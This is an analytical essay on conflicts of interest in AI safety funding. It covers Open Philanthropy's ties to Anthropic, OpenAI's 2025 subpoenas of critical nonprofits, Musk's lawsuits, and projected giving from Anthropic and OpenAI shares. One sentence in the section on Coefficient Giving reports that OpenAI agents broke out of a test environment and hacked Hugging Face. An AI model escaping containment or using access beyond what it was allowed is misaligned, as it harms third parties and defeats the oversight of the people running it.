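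In 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff most likely believed sincerely that quiet work did more good and that a new protest group might embarrass them. Their ties to Anthropic may have made those beliefs more comfortable to hold. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Elmore, wrote that money, status and peer pressure strongly affect even people who think they are immune. If he is right, the staff who dealt with her could not have determined whether those ties influenced them just by examining their own motives.

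### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would be what Open Philanthropy's staff wrote to Elmore in 2023, and to one another about her. She could publish her side of the correspondence. Her accusation would look much stronger if staff mentioned Anthropic's reaction, even without mentioning shares, and much weaker if they discussed her inexperience or the politics of a treaty. A record of who took part in the decision, and of whether Muehlhauser recused himself, would show how far the ties to Anthropic could have influenced it.

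A second test is how the same team treated similar requests at the time. If it also turned down an inexperienced organiser who wanted to protest only against OpenAI or Google, that would point to a dislike of protest, or of beginners. If it funded such a person while refusing Elmore, the difference would be hard to explain without reference to Anthropic. Open Philanthropy published the grants it made but not the requests it rejected, so outsiders can check whether it funded such organisers but not whether it turned any down.

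It would also help to know whether PauseAI US applied again after the couple gave away their shares in early 2025, and what answer it got. Elmore complained about denied applications in June 2025, but she didn't give their dates or name the funders. It is also unclear whether Open Philanthropy ever offered to recommend her to other donors, as Muehlhauser says it did for right-of-centre groups that Good Ventures would not support.

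## OpenAI's subpoenas and the opposite charge, that rivals' shareholders pay for attacks

Elmore believes that a funder protected one lab from its critics. In 2025 OpenAI suspected almost the reverse, that people with money in rival companies were paying for attacks on it. OpenAI's lawyers used Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company to demand records from at least seven nonprofits, including Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and the Midas Project, the watchdog group behind *The OpenAI Files*.

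Both suspicions could be right, because an Anthropic shareholder who cared about the investment would have reason both to spare Anthropic and to fund campaigns against OpenAI.

### Musk as donor, owner and litigant

Musk fits OpenAI's description better than anyone. He helped found the company as a nonprofit in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2015 he also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for AI safety research. He now controls a rival lab, xAI.

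OpenAI (2025) gave its version of the break with Musk in its counterclaims to his lawsuit. It alleged that he had pledged $1 billion and paid only a small part. In 2017 he asked to be chief executive and majority owner of a planned for-profit company, and his co-founders refused. He then proposed absorbing OpenAI into Tesla, and left the board in February 2018 after they refused that too. OpenAI offered him shares when it set up a for-profit arm in 2019. He declined them and, according to OpenAI, did not object to the new structure.

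This is an opponent's account, although it quotes Musk's own messages. If it is broadly right, it is hard to believe he sued only because he thought OpenAI should have remained a nonprofit. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking labs to pause, and he incorporated xAI the same month. He sued OpenAI the following year, and in February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for it. But OpenAI had become far more valuable after it released ChatGPT in late 2022, so a co-founder without a rival company might have sued at about the same time.

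The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company. Musk accused Altman of betraying a charity. Both could be right, since someone who wants to hurt a competitor may still have a good legal argument. Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025) reports that more than 30 former OpenAI employees also asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company's restructuring. Some probably still held OpenAI shares and, if so, were arguing against their own financial interest.

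### What OpenAI demanded

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. In an American civil case, lawyers can send one to people who are not being sued, and a court can punish anyone who ignores it without a good reason. OpenAI's counterclaims alleged that Musk was running a campaign of press attacks, harassing lawsuits and a sham takeover bid. Secret payments to OpenAI's critics would have supported that allegation.

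On 12 August 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk, as the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reports. A week later a man with legal papers came to the door of Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder and only employee.

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI demanded to know who had given the Midas Project money, when and how much. It also demanded all the group's documents and messages about OpenAI's governance and structure, including confidential conversations with former employees. Others that OpenAI subpoenaed were Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and the campaign group Ekō.

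A sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with his subpoena during dinner. In it, OpenAI requested his communications about SB 53, a California bill that would make frontier labs publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Encode was helping to pass the bill, while OpenAI was asking the governor's office to exempt companies that had signed up to certain federal or international safety agreements. Encode's lobbying on the bill had no obvious connection to Musk.

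OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. In *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI*, Al-Sibai gives Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as examples, and names Moskovitz and eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, whom she describes as Anthropic investors, as further possibilities. Moskovitz had by then given his shares, worth about $500 million, to a nonprofit.

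Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas in October. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had not "fully disclosed" its funding. He wrote in a post that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*).

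That was a reasonable question to ask about a group that had joined the argument in court, but OpenAI asked for far more than the answer. Johnston said he would have replied to a simple question about Musk's money with "man I wish". His group's public tax form showed that it had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how the funding question was relevant to the lawsuit. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

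Some people at OpenAI were uncomfortable too. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but thought it could fight him with information that was already public. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports his warning that abuses of power come from many small borderline choices that nobody resists. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, praised some of the company's work but condemned the "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy dealings.

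### Who pays the groups

Calvin wrote of Musk, "He doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him." The other groups accused of ties to Musk or Meta also denied them. But O'Leary had asked more broadly about stakes in any competitor, and for several of the groups the answer is yes.

Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that most of the group's money came from Omidyar's philanthropies. Recent tax filings show that grantmakers linked to him still contribute, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. If Omidyar did invest in Anthropic, Encode's main early backer had a stake in an OpenAI competitor.

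Tallinn is a clearer example, though Al-Sibai does not mention him. In 2024 he funded Encode, the Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He is also a director of the Future of Life Institute, so at least four of the seven nonprofits had ties to a major Anthropic shareholder. If the Midas Project received its $31,000 grant in the year Johnston was describing, Tallinn supplied more than 40% of its income that year.

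The fund publishes these grants, so OpenAI could have found them without a subpoena. Moskovitz first backed one of the seven in 2026, when he gave to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

None of this shows that the donors paid for attacks on a competitor. The grants were for general support, and outside recommenders helped choose them. Tallinn has since given more to PauseAI Global, which wants Anthropic to stop as well, than he gave these three groups in 2024. The groups also had an obvious reason to concentrate on OpenAI in 2025, since it was trying to change the terms of its nonprofit's control. Anthropic had never been a nonprofit, so its critics had no similar change to oppose.

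OpenAI has not produced an example of a donor telling a group which lab to attack, or withdrawing support when a group began attacking Anthropic. Either would make O'Leary's suspicion much more credible.

### The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity

The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) was a more plausible suspect. It was new, its funding was obscure, and in February 2025 it sponsored a California bill that could have blocked OpenAI's restructuring. The bill's author rewrote it in March. O'Leary wrote to ask the group who funded it, and said that several of its public positions echoed Musk's.

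CANI's spokeswoman, Becky Warren, told Politico that Musk did not fund it. She said it had received money from Larry Lessig, a Harvard law professor who supports protections for AI whistleblowers, and from the family of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who died in 2024. Warren did not give amounts or say that these were the only donors.

OpenAI's evidence of a link to Musk was thin. Balaji's family had asked Musk to look into his death, which doesn't suggest that Musk was financing the coalition. OpenAI also noticed that CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a business called Tesla Place, LLC. The couple who owned the house explained that the name came from the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

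In July 2025 OpenAI complained to California's Fair Political Practices Commission, alleging that CANI had broken state lobbying laws and had hidden ties to Musk, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). The commission does not appear to have announced a result. It is still unclear who supplied most of CANI's money, because the group was too new in 2025 to have filed a tax return and the public versions of such returns generally leave out donors' names.

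### What the subpoenas found and how Musk's case ended

OpenAI seems to have learned very little from the subpoenas. Encode replied that it would not hand over any documents because Musk did not fund it, and Calvin told Goldman in October 2025 that he had heard nothing from OpenAI since. Johnston also avoided producing everything the company had asked for. OpenAI has not published anything from the subpoenas showing that Musk paid any of the seven groups to oppose it. This doesn't fully clear them, since a group that refuses to open its records gives no evidence beyond its own denial.

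In August 2025 a judge who had let OpenAI investigate Musk's takeover plans said the court was reconsidering because of how much information the company was trying to collect. At the end of the month a magistrate judge postponed further inquiries into the bid and any part Meta had played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

OpenAI kept up the accusation against Musk himself. In April 2026 Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Kwon cited a *New Yorker* story that Musk had hired investigators to find damaging information about Altman, and OpenAI also alleged that Musk had colluded with Zuckerberg. California's attorney general was reviewing the letter, ArcaMax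 reports. If the *New Yorker* story is right, Musk worked against OpenAI in secret, but he did so through private investigators, and the story doesn't implicate the nonprofits.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial of Musk's lawsuit and about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had wronged its nonprofit (Fortune, 2026).

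The jury also never reached OpenAI's defense of "unclean hands", which bears directly on Musk's conflict of interest. This doctrine can stop people from winning if they behaved badly in the same matter. OpenAI said Musk had tried to hire away its employees to build a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal, The Decoder (2026) reports. The appeal appears to be undecided. OpenAI had completed its restructuring in October 2025, seven months before the verdict.

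Musk's company xAI has also sued OpenAI directly, accusing it of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. A judge dismissed the case in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The following month xAI gave notice that it would appeal, and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

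Musk's case is weak evidence of how Tallinn or Moskovitz behave. He controls the rival company and sues in his own name, so a victory over OpenAI could help him directly. A donor with a small stake in Anthropic would get only a small share of whatever Anthropic gained from OpenAI's troubles.

### The charge that safety money serves Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Regulatory capture happens when a company or industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to make law for the whole country.

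The following month Sacks attributed much of Americans' distrust of AI to a $1 billion campaign by billionaires from effective altruism, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. She traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin. The first three all invested in Anthropic, Bankman-Fried through FTX.

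Amodei answered that people were making inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policies, and said he agreed with Vice President Vance about encouraging AI's benefits while limiting its harms. He also argued that Anthropic had no reason to damage start-ups, because they were among its most important customers. Open Philanthropy told *Fortune* that it valued technological progress and supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks. It responded to the charge of spreading gloom without mentioning its donors' shares or its staff's ties to Anthropic.

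SB 53 is a useful test of the charge because Anthropic was the only major lab to support the bill, and Encode had worked on it with money from an Anthropic shareholder. That looks suspicious, but the law's heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they cover Anthropic but not most of the start-ups that regulatory capture would be expected to hurt.

Anthropic's support for strict controls on chip exports to China fits Sacks's theory better, because those controls hold back Chinese competitors and do Anthropic little harm. But many people with no connection to Anthropic also support the controls for national security reasons.

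Sacks's larger claim, that donors manufactured public distrust, is also doubtful. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these billionaires talk about. And it is hard to see why Tallinn would fund campaigns to halt Anthropic's main business if he were trying to serve the company.

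A financial tie is also easier to find than to interpret, as Reid Hoffman's part in the quarrel shows. Hoffman, a venture capitalist, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said that his firm had invested in it. Sacks responded by attacking the political causes Hoffman funds. Sacks was also a venture capitalist before he joined the government, so critics can question his motives too.

### What these accusations cost campaigners

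The subpoenas were expensive even for groups that handed over few or no documents. Lawyers working for free saved Encode thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands. Calvin told the *San Francisco Standard* that if OpenAI had meant to make his group's work harder, it had partly succeeded. Every insurer Johnston approached for legal insurance turned him down, at least one because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

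A donor's shares can also damage a group that knows nothing about them. A small group can look up Tallinn's connection to Anthropic, but it cannot find out which nonprofit holds the shares that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away. It may learn of a tie only when an opponent uses it against the group, and any explanation it gives then will sound like an excuse.

A well-known funder's name may be enough for opponents to attack a critic's funding, even if they find no shares. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* describes asking for comment from Build American AI, a group funded by an industry-backed political committee. A representative called Leamer replied that Transformer's staff had worked for or taken money from organisations, including Open Philanthropy, that were on "an ideological crusade". Transformer already published a full list of its donors.

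Sympathetic commentators are open to similar suspicion. *OpenAI #15*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, defended Encode and mocked the idea that OpenAI's critics formed a conspiracy. Mowshowitz had also served on the Survival and Flourishing Fund track that recommended most of Encode's 2025 grant, and he had received a gift from Tallinn. He may well have supported Encode because he admired its work, but someone looking for a conspiracy could easily present those facts as proof of one.

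Publishing every donor's name would settle some of these suspicions but might reduce giving. An engineer who works with OpenAI, or a business that buys its services, may not want the company to know about a gift to its critics. American courts have long recognised this danger. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights group, to name its members, and in 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state. Those rulings limit what governments can demand, but in 2010 the federal appeals court that covers California applied similar reasoning when private opponents in a lawsuit demanded a campaign's internal messages.

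People on both sides of the AI debate have hidden their funding. In 2026 child-safety groups discovered that OpenAI was behind a coalition they had been asked to join, according to Futurism's *Open Secrets*. One recipient of the coalition's emails called them "pretty misleading". Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises political groups on the safety side for passing money through an organisation that does not have to name its donors.

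Campaigners could answer O'Leary's question without giving OpenAI everything it demanded. They could ask their largest donors about any shares in AI companies and publish the answers, while leaving small donors anonymous. The Midas Project could have done this without handing over any conversations with former OpenAI employees.

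## Donors whose money comes from the labs themselves

Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn were already rich when they invested in Anthropic. The company's founders and staff got their shares for building it, and many of them have promised to give a large part away. OpenAI's nonprofit parent is a similar new donor, because nearly all its wealth is OpenAI stock. Together these donors could soon give far more than all AI safety funders have given so far, and they have closer ties to the labs than outside investors do.

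Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted count, which includes shares it has promised but not yet issued. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $87.64 on 23 November. Most of the promised gifts are in shares, so their value can change by billions of dollars in a day.

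### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The 80% they have pledged to donate was worth $112 billion at the listing price. Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014, so the pledge is about fourteen times as large.

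The founders do not have to keep their pledges, which Anthropic calls "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its listing documents. Each founder decides how much to give, when and to whom, and may give through a charity, a private foundation or a donor-advised fund.

They also have to wait longest to sell. Canelakes reports that their lockup, the period after a listing when existing shareholders may not sell freely, lasts up to a year. It could end earlier, after Anthropic publishes its results for the third quarter of 2027, and they may be able to sell some shares after about 180 days. The Associated Press reports that, according to the Treasury secretary, at least one founder plans to give sooner, to a US government savings programme for children.

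If the founders do keep the promise, their ties to the company will still be strong. The remaining 20% of their shares was worth about $28 billion at the listing price, or $4 billion each on average. They would also keep their votes. Sataua explains that a founder can stay in the jointly owned company that holds the founders' majority by keeping 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing. Moskovitz could give away his stake and have no further duty to defend Anthropic, but a founder who gave away 98% would still be running the company that protesters want to stop.

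It is also unclear how much of this money will go to AI safety. Dario Amodei described the pledge in a January 2026 essay and linked it to inequality, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". A founder could keep the pledge by giving only to fight poverty or disease, without ever having to choose between funding a safety laboratory and funding a protest group.

### Staff shares and donor-advised funds

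About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its share donation programme. For each share pledged, the company adds three if the employee has been there long enough, or one if they are newer. Canelakes reports a TechCrunch estimate that staff had pledged about $23 billion, which would draw roughly $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95. The average match is therefore about 2.3 to one, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares must belong to longer-serving staff. They joined when Anthropic was smaller and closer to effective altruism, so the movement's favourite causes may receive more money than one would expect from a survey of the whole staff.

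Much of this money will pass through donor-advised funds, where the charity running the account normally follows the employee's advice on grants. A gift to one of these funds is irrevocable, but how firmly a pledge binds the employee before the gift is made depends on the company's plan. The law sets no annual minimum for grants from these accounts, so the money can sit there for years.

Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027. The lockup for most holders lasts up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, though it could end sooner once Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Some employees already have cash, because Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

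An employee cannot profit from shares already in a donor-advised fund, just as Moskovitz and Tuna cannot profit from the shares they gave away. But a current employee usually owns other shares, draws a salary and works every day with people a campaign against the lab would attack. The amount the fund can give also depends on Anthropic's share price until the charity running the fund sells the stock.

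Donor-advised funds also make it hard to see who supports whom. The charity running the accounts publishes its grants but does not have to say which employee advised each one. If an Anthropic engineer gave $1 million to PauseAI US this way, outsiders might see only a grant from the charity.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic is also setting aside shares of its own. In October 2026, its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund with 5% of the company. The fund received 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion at the 23 November share price. The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reports that the baseline is the listing price, which would allow the next addition at about $124.50 a share.

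The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity with its own trustees. Anthropic chose this form so it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. Under this form, Anthropic also controls the grants and has no legal minimum to spend each year. Anthropic has promised more detail on how it will run the fund but has not announced when payments will start.

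The fund may have little to do with AI safety. Anthropic says it will keep its safety research inside the company, and it gives helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts as an example of what the fund could support. It has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. That rule is sensible for a company that White House advisers accuse of buying influence, but lobbying is a large part of Encode's and PauseAI US's work. So they might get no money from the fund even if nobody at Anthropic objected to their criticism.

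Anthropic still pays for political work separately. In 2026 it gave $40 million, about 90 times the yearly budget of PauseAI US, to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and backs candidates who support them. Anthropic broadly wants the rules that the group campaigns for.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, owns 26% of the company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion in January 2026, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The foundation can also appoint the company's board, as Olson notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026).

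In January all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. "They're tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The overlap may have changed since then, because the foundation announced in September that Paul Christiano was joining its board. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, advised Open Philanthropy in 2017 while sharing a house with Karnofsky and Dario Amodei.

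Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the payout rule for private foundations, which would require it to spend about $6.5 billion a year based on its OpenAI stake. It can also keep a larger share of a company than a private foundation normally could. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

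The OpenAI Foundation's conflict of interest is larger than any other donor's in this dispute. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation $13 billion, more than Coefficient Giving has directed in its whole history. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, presents the connection as an advantage, because the foundation has more to give when OpenAI does well. Tallinn says much the same about his own AI shares, but he does not run Anthropic, whereas most of the foundation's directors are also responsible for OpenAI and would have to consider grants to its opponents. Recusal would hardly help, since it would exclude nearly the whole board.

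The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached oversight conditions when they approved OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that had fought to preserve nonprofit control, still wants the OpenAI Foundation to spread its wealth across other investments. That would protect the foundation's grants if OpenAI's value fell, but the foundation and the company would still share directors, who could be just as reluctant to fund a campaign against OpenAI even if the foundation sold half its shares.

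### What the OpenAI Foundation has funded

The OpenAI Foundation's plans include AI safety, but its best-documented grants are for other work. Its home page lists "AI Resilience" as one of three main programmes and describes it as technical solutions for maximising AI's benefits and minimising its risks. The page lists no grantees for the programme. The foundation earlier promised $25 billion for this work and health combined, without saying how it would divide the money or when it would spend it.

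The health programme has moved faster. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the programme, previously worked at Coefficient Giving.

Two rounds of community grants went to food, arts, journalism and other local causes with no special connection to AI safety. The first gave $40.5 million to more than 200 nonprofits in December 2025, and the second gave $50 million to 163 more in October 2026. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes the second round's grants as unrestricted and says recipients may use any company's AI tools or none.

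PICO California, a network of religious and community groups, belongs to the coalition Eyes on OpenAI and had been campaigning against the company. It was selected for $450,000 in the first round, more than twice the average grant. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the money came with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities. He planned to stay in the coalition.

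In this case, a lab's own nonprofit funded a critic without requiring silence. But by then the attorneys general had already approved the restructuring that the coalition had opposed. McKellar's main request was also for the foundation to give away more money, which is much easier for OpenAI to accept than a demand to stop training new models. PICO's grant is therefore weak evidence of how the foundation would respond to an application from PauseAI Global.

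OpenAI itself, rather than the foundation, offered $2 million in late 2025 for research on the harms of AI. Some critics called the programme "grantwashing". They worried that small grants would give researchers a conflict of interest and delay independent work without addressing the largest risks.

### Where the $37 billion projection comes from

Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, published the most widely quoted forecast in May 2026. She put the combined charitable wealth of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion, and assumed they would spend a tenth of it, or $37 billion, each year. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, rounded this to about $40 billion in an interview (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*) and compared it to four or five Gates Foundations.

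The projection depends heavily on how fast the donors spend. If they spent 5% a year, the same wealth would produce $18.5 billion. No law requires any of the three to spend at either rate. The largest, the OpenAI Foundation, would need to give $13 billion a year to match the projection on its $130 billion stake, but it plans to give $1 billion or a little more in 2026. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

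Annual giving depends just as much on share prices. Ransohoff thought it could approach $100 billion if the companies doubled in value and donors spent faster. If donors kept spending a tenth of their wealth each year, doubling that wealth would bring giving only to $74 billion. To reach $100 billion, they would have to spend about 13.5% a year. But her figure predates Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which would add $7 billion a year if it also spent a tenth.

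One participant in the funding debate estimates that donors will give AI safety nonprofits about $1.6 billion in 2026, three-quarters of it through Coefficient Giving. At that level, a little over 4% of the projected $37 billion would double the field's income. The estimate looks high, because Coefficient expects to give about $2 billion this year and half of that is for global health, which leaves only about $1 billion for everything else. If the estimate is too high, an even smaller share would be enough.

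TNW warns that outside scrutiny of the labs is coming to depend on the labs' own share prices, so a crash could cut funding for scrutiny just as the need for it grows. Whether the need would grow depends on what caused the crash. If AI progress stalled, less money for safety might do little harm, as Tallinn argues. If the cause was a serious accident or a government ban, there would be more to investigate and less money to do it. A successful adversarial campaign could also reduce this funding, which gives every nonprofit that depends on these donations a reason to hope the campaign fails.

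### Coefficient Giving as adviser

Many newly rich employees will want someone else to choose their grants. Smith calls Coefficient Giving "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main routes for the new money. When Coefficient changed its name in November 2025, it divided its work into cause-specific funds that outside donors can join. It looks for people who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation offer similar services.

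Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and did not have the same personal stake as other players in the quarrel between Anthropic and OpenAI. He said he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient would become, because Anthropic's donors were a lot of individuals. In an earlier public discussion, he had said that it might grow a lot but he did not expect it to be overwhelmingly dominant.

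His denial is fair about where the money has come from, since most of it came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. Coefficient also funds work that OpenAI has found useful. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked Redwood Research and METR to investigate, and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two METR researchers. Coefficient had given Redwood a $36.6 million grant the previous November.

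The denial will be harder to defend if Anthropic's staff become some of Coefficient's biggest clients. An adviser that wants their business has a reason not to recommend groups that might offend them, even if it owns no shares and none of its staff have friends at the company. This incentive would add to the existing personal ties between Coefficient's staff and Anthropic.

Delegating also reduces the variety of opinions behind the grants. A thousand employees choosing for themselves might include fifty who wanted to fund protest. If they all gave to one AI safety fund, its managers would decide whether protest got any money. In a post quoted by Transformer, Coefficient acknowledged a version of this problem, conceding that it held a large share of AI safety funding and asking other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Employees could do that only by choosing some grants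 without Coefficient's help.

### Which groups are likely to gain

*Transformer* predicts that Anthropic's staff will favour groups whose work makes the company look responsible, such as nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, carry out alignment research or design practical rules for labs. It thinks PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable, another campaign group, are unlikely to receive much. *Transformer* discloses that it gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, which could also be affected by the problem it describes.

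Karnofsky led the work on the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in February 2026. The policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky wrote that many Anthropic employees had social ties to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

A reviewer can depend on Anthropic shares without owning any. Suppose a testing group receives 60% of its income from Anthropic employees and finds that the company's newest model is too dangerous to release. Publishing the result could annoy its donors and lower the value of the shares they planned to give next year. The group's staff could see this problem without any employee threatening them. METR already refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, and from people it works with directly on major risk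 decisions.

In early 2026 a critic within effective altruism described how the same pressure could affect the whole field. The movement encouraged people to work on AI safety, and some of them joined Anthropic and became rich. They will give through advisers and charities that the movement built, including groups that assess Anthropic. Because these colleagues share information, friends and a financial interest, they will tend to fund similar groups. Groups that fit their preferences can hire and expand while others stay small, even if no one decides to punish critics.

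The critic compares this to a drug company paying the institute that evaluates its medicines. The medicines may work and the researchers may be honest, but the institute would still find it hard to report a failure. The comparison fits evaluators better than protest groups, since nobody relies on PauseAI for a neutral verdict on Anthropic's models. Protesters are more likely to be harmed by losing staff and public attention to richer groups with milder demands.

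Much of this selection may have happened before anyone received shares. People who thought Anthropic should not exist mostly didn't apply to work there, and the people who joined tended to believe that a careful lab could make AI safer. Someone with that belief will naturally prefer alignment research to a blockade. Another participant in these debates, whose argument doesn't depend on greed, expects the biggest Anthropic donors to be too optimistic about solving alignment to spend their money on a pause.

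In 2023, Karnofsky said he would pause AI development if it were up to him. In 2026, as an Anthropic employee, he argued for measures that help companies reduce risks without slowing down. The two views are consistent if he thinks a pause is desirable but unattainable. Critics see motivated reasoning. His public statements fit either explanation, so it is hard to tell whether his interests shaped his views.

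Donors who never worked at a lab show the same tilt. Coefficient, which is funded mostly by Facebook money, gave Redwood one grant worth about 80 times PauseAI US's 2026 budget. If Anthropic's staff later split their donations the same way, their shares need not be the reason.

### Predictions for the next five years

The critic who described the mechanism also made three predictions to test it, covering the five years to early 2031. He predicted that money from Anthropic shares would exceed 40% of all funding for AI safety nonprofits, and that groups that recommend binding limits on frontier AI would grow more slowly than the field as a whole. He also predicted that METR's budget would grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR found substantial money from governments or outside the industry.

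AI safety could easily come to depend on money from Anthropic's staff. If the $76 billion in staff pledges and matching shares paid out a tenth each year, and one dollar in seven went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.1 billion a year from them. With other funding at $1.6 billion, that would be about 40% of the total. This dependence alone would not show that any group had softened its criticism.

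Slower growth among groups that want binding limits would be more revealing, though it could have other causes. Some of these groups are new or badly managed, and some may not want to grow quickly. METR is a poor test because it turns down money that its competitors can accept, so its budget could lag even if Anthropic employees admired its independence.

He also said he would be wrong if sources outside the industry supplied more than half of all AI safety funding and if nonprofits' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic. However, his first prediction and the first of these conditions could both come true, because Anthropic money could reach 45% while outside sources supplied 55%. That outcome is possible because governments and older foundations such as Hewlett and MacArthur have begun to fund work on AI safety.

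It would be better to compare donors with similar beliefs and different finances. If effective altruists who own no AI shares gave 5% of their AI safety donations to protest groups and Anthropic's staff gave 0.5%, belief alone would be a less convincing explanation. Former employees who had sold their shares would make a useful third group. Because donor-advised funds conceal who recommended each grant, researchers would probably have to ask the donors.

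### Staff who might fund critics

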